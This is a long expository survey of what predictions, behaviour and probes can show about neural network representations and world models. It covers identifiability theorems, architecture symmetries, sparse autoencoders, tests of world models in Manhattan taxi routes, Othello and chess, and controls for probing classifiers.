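### Predictions that are only nearly equal

Real networks never agree exactly. The usual measure of their disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two networks' probabilities, weighted by the first network's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the networks' hidden layers.

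KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one network, given a photograph of a cat, assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to "chair" and 10⁻⁹ to "spaceship", and another network swaps the two numbers. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.000007, but the log ratio of chair to spaceship is 6.9 in one network and −6.9 in the other. The proof of the linear-head theorem relies on such ratios as much as on those between likely outputs.

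Nielsen and colleagues construct two networks that can make nearly identical predictions from very different hidden vectors. In the first, each class has a readout vector of length ρ, and the hidden vectors for that class cluster around its direction. The second is arranged the same way, except that some classes have swapped directions. As ρ grows, both networks become almost certain of the correct class, so their predictions converge while the hidden vectors stay where they were. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation-based score of linear similarity (1 is a perfect match) stayed at about 0.001.

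A similar rearrangement appeared in two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network's last hidden layer had only two neurons. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, higher than for any of the simulated pairs. The example therefore shows that equally good networks can differ internally, which is less surprising than the theorem.

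Close logits are more informative. Lee and Kondor show that if the squared distance between the two networks' logit vectors averages at most ε², a single linear map turns the first network's hidden vectors into the second's with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ is the smallest factor by which the second network's readout matrix stretches any vector. If that matrix shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero, σ is small and the guarantee is weak.

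Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance between predictions that gives unlikely outputs the same weight as likely ones. If two networks' predictions are a distance ε apart, the dissimilarity of their last hidden layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of neurons in each of those layers. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two neurons but 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative. In experiments with small networks on artificial data, widening the earlier layers from 16 to 256 neurons made both the predictions and the last hidden layers more alike, so large networks may be more similar than the bound guarantees.

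### Earlier layers

The linear-head theorem depends on the linear step from the last hidden layer to the logits, so it does not extend to earlier layers, where networks with identical predictions can differ even in what is linearly decodable. In the lamp example, if network B has an additional layer that computes b from a and a XOR b, both networks can report the state of both lamps without error, but a linear readout can recover the second lamp's state only from A's layer.

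Language models can also come to make nearly the same predictions without becoming more alike internally. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, corrupted a language model and then trained it to match the original's outputs. Its top prediction then agreed with the original's 98% of the time, but its internal layers were no better aligned with the original's than before this training. Training it to match the internal layers instead raised a standard similarity score to about 0.99, but the top predictions almost never agreed.

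*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* gives conditions under which earlier layers must nearly agree. Let g be the part of the network from a given layer to the output. The theorem assumes that g is smooth, never sends two different activation vectors to the same output, and stretches or shrinks distances between nearby vectors by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activation vectors must also fill a convex region, one without holes or dents.

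If two networks have the same outputs, applying the first network's g and then the inverse of the second's converts the first network's activations into the second's. This map changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By a theorem of geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift). Here the map differs from a rigid motion by at most c√(2L + L²) times the diameter of the region, where c depends only on the number of dimensions.

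The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so guaranteeing an error below 10% of the diameter would require L below 0.000014, which means the later layers could change distances by no more than 0.0014%. The theorem's qualitative prediction has better support. In an experiment, pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances less.

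For claims about world states, the assumption that g maps different vectors to different outputs may be the hardest to accept. A network violates this assumption if it distinguishes two board positions internally but makes the same prediction for both. The assumption about distances is also difficult to test, as the paper acknowledges, though some common training techniques push networks toward satisfying it.

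The paper's extension to language models also has a gap. It measures distortion between the earlier layer and the last hidden layer, but identical predictions fix the last hidden layer only up to a linear map. If the earlier layer is taken to be the last hidden layer itself, g does nothing and L is zero, so the two networks should agree up to a rigid motion. But the stretched network above differs from the original by more than a rigid motion, even if its hidden vectors fill a convex region. Measuring distances at the log-probabilities, which are the same in both networks, would repair the argument, but the readout would then have to preserve distances too.

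In practice, the internal vectors of different language models agree only partially. For two separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-160M, the best reordering of neurons left an average error of 22% of the largest distance between any two vectors. The best rigid motion left 15% and the best linear map 13%. These errors are larger relative to typical distances between vectors.

### Symmetries of the architecture

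A transformer's predictions do not determine the geometry of some of its activations. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position in the text, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how much one position draws on another. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix and every query by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all the dot products unchanged. Queries and keys can therefore be transformed in the same way as readout weights and hidden vectors, and the same stretch by 3 can turn two orthogonal keys into keys with a cosine of 0.8.

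Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Yao and colleagues show that this removes much of the freedom, but each pair can still have its own rotation and scale, which is enough to change cosines.

KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other. This distance is the same in both networks.

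The symmetry between queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream has its own symmetry: one can rotate it without changing the network's predictions if the weights that read from it and write to it rotate as well. Han notes that learned scaling factors in the normalisation steps make this symmetry only approximate. Rotations preserve angles, so neither symmetry rules out claims about angles in the residual stream.

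### From mixtures to single variables

The comparisons so far have been only between networks. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, connect the hidden layer to the world by assuming that hidden variables z in the world determine the label probabilities through softmax(Wz), the same form as the end of a network. If a network predicts these probabilities perfectly, its last hidden layer must be linear in z, apart from any activity that the readout ignores.

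This is a strong assumption. If latitude were one of the variables, for example, the log-odds between any two labels would have to change linearly with latitude.

The layer also needs at least n′ neurons, where n′ is the number of independent combinations of variables that affect the labels. This number is the rank of W after subtracting its average row from every row, which doesn't change the probabilities. With fewer neurons, the best encoding is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders predicted better than linear ones when the layer had two, four or six neurons, and both predicted almost perfectly when it had eight or ten.

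Even when the encoding is linear, each neuron may carry a mixture of variables. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which one can recover the variables individually.

In one setting, the label comes first and determines the distribution of the variables, as when a person decides on a digit and then draws it. The variables and activations are non-negative, and the layer has as many neurons as there are variables. The theorem applies to the network with the smallest average squared activation among those that predict equally well, with the variance of each neuron held fixed. In that network, each neuron encodes a single variable.

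Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1, and every neuron has variance 1. A neuron that encodes z₁ has an average squared activation of 2. One that encodes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has a higher mean, so its average squared activation is 3. A neuron that encodes (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would have an average of only 1, but the network cannot express this mixture because it is sometimes negative.

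In simulations, almost every configuration recovered the variables up to a linear map, but neurons aligned with single variables only when both the variables and the activations were non-negative. Alignment got much worse when the variables could be negative, as latitude and many other physical quantities can.

The other setting has more variables than neurons, but only a few variables are nonzero at a time. Suppose three variables share two neurons and contribute along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one variable can be nonzero, the activations (2, 2) mean that the third variable equals 2. If two can be nonzero, the same activations could also mean that the first and second variables both equal 2. The variables can be recovered when no two permitted states produce the same activations.

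This kind of decoding requires knowing the directions. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to find them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the variables almost perfectly. When an algorithm learned the dictionary without labels, its features had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables if only one variable was active at a time, and a lower correlation if more were active.

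Despite these results, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations may find different features. Two features that each have a correlation of 0.86 with the same variable can have a correlation as low as 0.48 with each other. A sparsity penalty rules out most ways of mixing features. Yao and colleagues note that it leaves only reorderings and sign changes as free transformations of the code. However, there may still be more than one best dictionary, and training may not find any of them.

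Even perfect agreement between two autoencoders would not show how their features relate to the world. Suppose that each activation vector is the sum of one direction for color (red or blue) and one for shape (circle or square). The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary of these directions uses two features per input, with a total activation of 2. A dictionary of the four combinations, such as "red circle", uses one feature per input, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the usual sparsity penalty favors the combinations because their total activation is lower. Two autoencoders could therefore both learn the combinations and miss color and shape as separate variables.

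Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in real networks, where nobody knows the true variables. In image models, neurons that scored higher on a measure of interpretability tended to have closer counterparts in other models. The pattern was weaker in language models. In recordings from two monkeys, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant.

### Stating a claim in full

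Because different layers and measurements tolerate different changes of coordinates, Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a representation should specify four things: the group of changes it ignores, the mathematical object it concerns, the procedure that produces the object, and the property, or predicate, that the object is supposed to have. Two claims about truth in a language model could look like this:

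| | A linear readout separates true from false sentences | The truth direction is at right angles to the sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Invertible affine maps | Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling |
| Object | A set of readout weights and a constant | A pair of lines |
| Procedure | Fit a classifier, with no penalty on large weights | Subtract the average activations of opposite classes, once for truth and once for sentiment |
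| Predicate | Accuracy on new sentences exceeds 90% | The cosine is zero |

Changing coordinates before applying the procedure must have the same effect as changing them afterwards, and it must not alter whether the predicate holds. A penalty on large weights would violate the first condition, because stretching an axis changes which weights are large. The group of coordinate changes must also include every change that the architecture allows without altering the network's function, which rules out claims about angles between keys.

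Researchers can shift from one claim to another within a single study without acknowledging it. Yao and colleagues' main example is work by Arditi and colleagues on the direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector and used it in two ways, adding it to the activations and removing its direction from them. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what the "refusal direction" is, because the effect of adding the vector depends on its length and the effect of removing its direction does not.

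Researchers could make almost any claim pass these tests by choosing a small enough group. Yao and colleagues reply that a claim is only as strong as the largest group under which it holds. They also accept the objection that training produces one particular network, whose angles and lengths are facts like any other, but they ask researchers to show that such facts recur across training runs before attributing them to anything more general. That seems fair, although someone who wants to monitor or modify a single deployed model may not need the more general claim.

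## What behaviour alone can show about a network's model of its world

Suppose we can give a network any input and record its output, but can't see its activations. A theorem about formal languages, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s, shows how much we could learn about the network's state this way.

### Histories with the same future

Suppose a device reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is even. Two histories are equivalent if adding the same digits to both always leads to the same later reports. The histories 1 and 1011 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s, but 1 and 11 are not, because 11 contains an even number. All histories therefore fall into two classes, even and odd.

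By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if there are finitely many classes, a finite-state machine can produce this behaviour. The smallest such machine has one state per class, and any two machines of that size that produce the behaviour are identical apart from the names of their states. Larger machines can also produce it. For example, a machine that counts the 1s modulo 4 has four states, and merging state 0 with 2 and state 1 with 3 gives the smallest machine.

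Behaviour can therefore identify which histories a system treats as the same, but not how it encodes them. One network might store parity in a single activation. Another might store the count modulo 4 in two activations, as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Parity is then the XOR of the two, so no linear readout can recover it from that layer, as with the second lamp in network B. If later layers compute the XOR, the two networks always give the same output. The second network also encodes counts of 0 and 2 differently, although this never affects its output.

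### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test networks that predict the next token in a sequence. If such a network allows exactly the right next tokens after every history, it has recovered the whole machine. Getting them nearly right is much weaker evidence that it has. The paper gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, 1,000 rows and no winner, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and treats every column as legal is right about more than 99% of boards, because a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs and is illegal only when it holds 1,000. For any two different boards, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them, but it may be hundreds of moves long.

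Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks which continuations the network allows after one but not the other. Precision is the share of these continuations that really do separate the states, and recall is the share of all truly separating continuations that the network gets right. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

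The main experiment used routes computed between the start and end points of real taxi rides, on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. For new origin-destination pairs, all three gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

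| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Linear readout finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks pass the usual checks in the first two columns (the 100% is rounded). Part of the low recall in the first two rows probably reflects the training data, since a network trained only on shortest routes should give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%. Vafa made a similar point about the game Othello in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, saying that random play shows the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

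The network trained on random walks gives the fairest test, and it still failed the compression test half the time. A pair of histories failed if a single turn in any of 30 sampled continuations fell below the threshold after the second history, so this result doesn't mean that the network confused half the intersections. With continuations of one turn, the same network scored 100%.

To see what map would fit the errors, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes with each network and reconstructed the streets that the routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made an illegal turn. For the random-walk network, the reconstructed map had streets that left intersections in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.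 The network's errors were therefore unlike random errors, but we can't conclude that the network represented the reconstructed map. If a network had a perfect map but lost track of its position, it would give directions suited to the wrong intersection, and the algorithm would turn those into false streets too.

The effect of detours is easier to interpret. At each turn, with some fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, then let it continue. When that probability was 1%, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and around 68% of routes that long would have no detours, so a single detour seems to have almost always made a route invalid. When the probability was 10%, only 8% of routes were valid. MIT reported that detours made all the navigation models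 fail, but the random-walk network still gave valid routes 97% of the time when the detour probability was 50%.

The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games scored 98% on compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0%. Some of the championship network's shortfall may not reflect a flaw in its model of the board, because earlier moves carry information about the players that a good predictor of human play could use. But the championship network also failed the detour test. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices, it completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game network.

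### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at how a trained network generalises from a small amount of new data. If the network organises its inputs by the state of the world, then after learning a label for one input it should tend to give the same label to other inputs that correspond to the same state.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets and suns in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of such a system depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. They made 100 small data sets in which each label was a linear function of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar labels to very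 different states and different labels to very similar ones.

Next they trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

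The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple learner with access to the true state.

That learner had an advantage over a network that sees only positions, which can't infer a light planet's mass because the planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the new training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose positions over time determine both masses in principle. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁e⁻ʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

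Another weakness of the test with linear labels is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. We can describe an orbit by the planet's position and velocity, or by the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse and the planet's place on it. If we know the star's mass, each description determines the other, but a linear function of one is usually a complicated function of the other. A network that had encoded the ellipse and the planet's place on it could therefore do badly on this test despite having all the information. Vafa and colleagues' version for board games avoids the problem because it uses only whether two histories lead to the same state.

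In that version, networks trained on Othello tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves and 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. The other four architectures showed the same pattern. In Myhill and Nerode's terms, the networks' groupings tended towards the classes we would get by comparing continuations of length one. Training on next moves most directly rewards telling these classes apart.

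The orbit result may also reflect one way of training transformers more than prediction in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends mainly on the recent past. Transformers with these assumptions built in did learn a Newtonian model, and the length of the history available to them affected which model they learned.

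### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Tests on typical histories can miss failures that a deliberate search would find. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a chess network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history. One illegal move after a legal history disproves soundness, and finding it doesn't require a probability threshold like the one in the taxi study, which Balogh and Jelasity consider ad hoc.

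They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three of the collections contained random games, and the other three contained games between people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

In the strongest attack, an adversary played White against the network, starting from 1,000 openings taken from the network's training games. On each turn, the adversary checked how the network would respond to every legal move, then played the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

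| Network, trained to predict the next token | Opening | Illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal move against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | From training games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | From training games | 11% | Just under 40% |
| 16 million human games | 60 random legal moves | 50% | 86% |

The network trained on human games looks fairly robust until play reaches positions unlike those in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it concentrates its predictions on a few good moves, which tends to bring play back towards positions like the ones it was trained on.

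These rates are per game, so they look worse than the equivalent rates per move. A network that chose a legal move 99.9% of the time would still make an illegal move in about 7% of games if it had to move 70 times. Many of the networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data, which probably reflects how they handle length more than how they track the board. The success rates are therefore a poor measure of how much of the board a network has missed, although this doesn't change the finding that all 24 networks were unsound.

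### A transition model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a positive result in *General agents contain world models*, using "world model" in the stricter sense that includes the rules by which the state changes. Their world has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, and we want to recover p.

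We can give the agent goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and can join goals with "or". The agent is general in the sense that, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. To find p, we give it a goal that works like a bet:

- If its first action is "left", it must then try a in s ten times and end up in s′ at most k times.
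- If its first action is "right", it must do the same but end up in s′ more than k times.

After the first action, the agent can't influence the odds. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best agent therefore goes right when k = 2 and left when k = 3, and the switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. Repeating this for every transition gives a model of the whole world, with an error of at most

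√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3 and goals of up to 101 steps, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. For a transition with p = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times p, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent must have learned about rare events. It also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal choices by such an agent put no useful bound on p.

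No known agent does well on every goal of this kind. In experiments with a random world of 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound useless. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents managed longer goals. Because general agents are better at some tasks than others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) looks for guarantees about one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

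In this theorem, "contain" means that someone who can query the agent with enough goals can calculate the transition probabilities. The model is extracted from the policy, the function from histories and goals to actions, and activations don't appear in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any layer encodes the probabilities in a form a simple readout could recover, or that the agent plans with them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown how the agent uses the model. But the extraction procedure is the same for every agent and world that meet the assumptions, so the information about a particular world must come from the agent.

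*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent sees only partially. The result holds even if all states look identical to the agent. Because the bet has no time limit, such an agent can wander at random after the first step and still have the best possible chance of winning. It uses its knowledge only to choose the likelier side at the start. An agent can therefore contain a transition model in this sense without being able to tell which state it is in.

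This seems odd because the goals refer to states that the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal in that world while knowing nothing about its hidden workings. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that one can repeatedly reset the world, and recover a model of how the observations change.

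The bets are in effect questions about transition probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that answers them all correctly has information about those probabilities. The theorem is most informative about agents whose ordinary tasks happen to involve similar questions.

### Lookup tables

Li and colleagues object to defining world models by behaviour at all. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The table would be easy to build, since there are fewer than 550,000 sequences, and the program would get perfect scores on compression and distinction. Yet they argue that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. Two histories that lead to the same board have separate entries in the table, which merely happen to match.

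For larger worlds, a network could not realistically store a complete table. Two choices at each of 90 turns would give about 10²⁷ routes from a single intersection in Manhattan, and the largest taxi network had 1.5 billion parameters. A network that handles random histories it has never seen must be using some regularity. But it could be using many partial rules that together cover the tested cases, so even an excellent score would not show whether all equivalent histories lead to the same internal state.

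Failure is more conclusive than success. If two histories lead to the same board and a network allows a move after one but not the other, its output can't be a function of the board alone, whatever its activations contain. If a network makes an illegal move after an unfamiliar but legal history, it has either lost part of the state or failed to act on it. This is true even if the history was unlike the training data, because how the board was reached wouldn't matter if the network had the complete state. A network can, however, have a representation of the state that works on familiar histories and fails on others.

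Behaviour alone can't show whether a network lacks a representation of the state or has one it doesn't use. In another of their attacks, Balogh and Jelasity chose moves to mislead a probe, a small model they had trained to predict the board from the last layer's activations. Among the networks trained on the largest collections of games, at most 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe predicted. In most cases, then, the activations contained enough information to rule out the illegal move.

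## Reading a state out of activations: probes and their controls

Balogh and Jelasity had a chess network's activations as well as its moves, so they could check whether it still represented the board correctly. They used a probe, the most common source of evidence for claims that a network represents something. Probes take little compute to train and very often succeed, even on networks that have learned nothing, so most research on them concerns how to interpret a success.

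### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents the part of speech of each word. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it", so the word alone doesn't always settle the matter. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech.
2. Run the model on each sentence, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activation vector h for each word at one layer.
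3. Set some of the sentences aside for testing.
4. On the rest, train a classifier to predict the label from h. A linear probe computes a score for each label, Wh + c, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Training adjusts W and c to make the correct labels more probable.
5. Report the accuracy on the test sentences.

High accuracy on new sentences shows that the probe has found a rule that generalises, but the accuracy may not be due to the network. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can predict most labels from a vector that only identifies the word. A powerful probe may also combine crude features of h in ways that no later part of the network does. Both explanations often apply at once, as when a probe memorises the label for each word and uses the activations only to identify the word.

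### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn with the frequencies of the real ones, and kept it the same in every sentence. "Love" might always be a preposition. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to identify the word and remember its label. The best possible accuracy is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences. They then defined

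selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 labels. For the first of these layers, they found:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
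| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since a probe that can learn most of an arbitrary table could have learned the parts of speech in the same way. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, hardly helped.

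Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are more accurate partly because they can identify words more easily there.

However, selectivity is a difference between accuracies on two tasks, and the control task may be the easier one. In another experiment, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: its target was always itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. With an untrained network, the selectivity was −9.0. The amount of information a layer holds about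 grammar can't be negative, so negative selectivity mainly shows that three fixed rules are easier to learn than English syntax.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. It was the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the least able to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. This doubt seems justified, because the activations supply the word's identity, which is most of what the control task requires.

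Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, still use selectivity to measure how decodable a concept is at each stage of training. But a control based on word identity is useful only if word identity is the shortcut of concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will make that run succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the vectors and their labels. All 50 of the main probes beat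 this control.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words absent from the training set. The control task doesn't fit this setup at all. Random labels for unseen words are unpredictable, so selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. The researchers argue that their split already makes memorisation impossible. That is true of whole words, but a probe could still memorise pieces that words share, for example that "ing" contains one i. A version of the experiment in which training and test words share no pieces closes this gap. Neither version rules out a probe that relies on word length, since longer words contain more of most letters. A baseline that predicts the count from word length alone would show how much this matters.

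### Can a network add information to its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, I(T; R), the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T. Let S be the sentence. The activations are a function of the sentence, and processing can't create information, so

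I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle reconstruct each sentence from its activations. This assumption is mild, because two sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same long list of real numbers. If it holds, the inequality also runs in the other direction, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, even if the network is untrained.

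On this view, the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned grammar disappears. Memorisation is not a flaw either, since people also memorise words. The uncertainty about the label minus the probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, so the best probe is the most accurate one.

Pimentel and colleagues used large nonlinear probes to compare a multilingual version of the transformer BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probing BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and probing the fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it did worse by an estimated 0.06 bits.

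That last figure can't be literally true. BERT's activations determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the activations can't contain less information than the vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes failed to extract everything from limited data. This seems to me to undermine mutual information as the goal of probing, because the differences we observe are in how easily a reader can extract a state. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one.

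One answer is to measure usable information, as in the two-lamp example, which depends on the family of probes allowed to read the activations. In both network A and network B, the activations have one bit of mutual information with the second lamp. The best linear probe that outputs probabilities extracts the whole bit from A but nothing from B, where it can do no better than assign 50% every time. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) defend this measure against Pimentel and colleagues' argument in *Conditional probing*. They point out that decrypting a message is useful even though it adds no information either.

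### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure ease of extraction by how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, she can send Bob that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%. However, Bob has no trained probe at the start.

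In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses it to compress the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block. If the labels follow a simple rule in the activations, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks cost little. In the "variational" version, Alice sends the probe's weights as well, so a complicated probe costs more. The two versions gave similar results.

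Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe and the online version:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

In the first row, selectivity is −2.6, but the real labels still take far fewer bits to encode than the random ones. In the second row, the accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. Code length also changed little across ten probe sizes, so using it reduces the need to tune the probe.

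Hewitt and colleagues note that using code length still requires choosing which family of probes Alice and Bob will use. Code length also generally depends on the coordinates of the activations, as does a classifier fitted with a penalty on large weights.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

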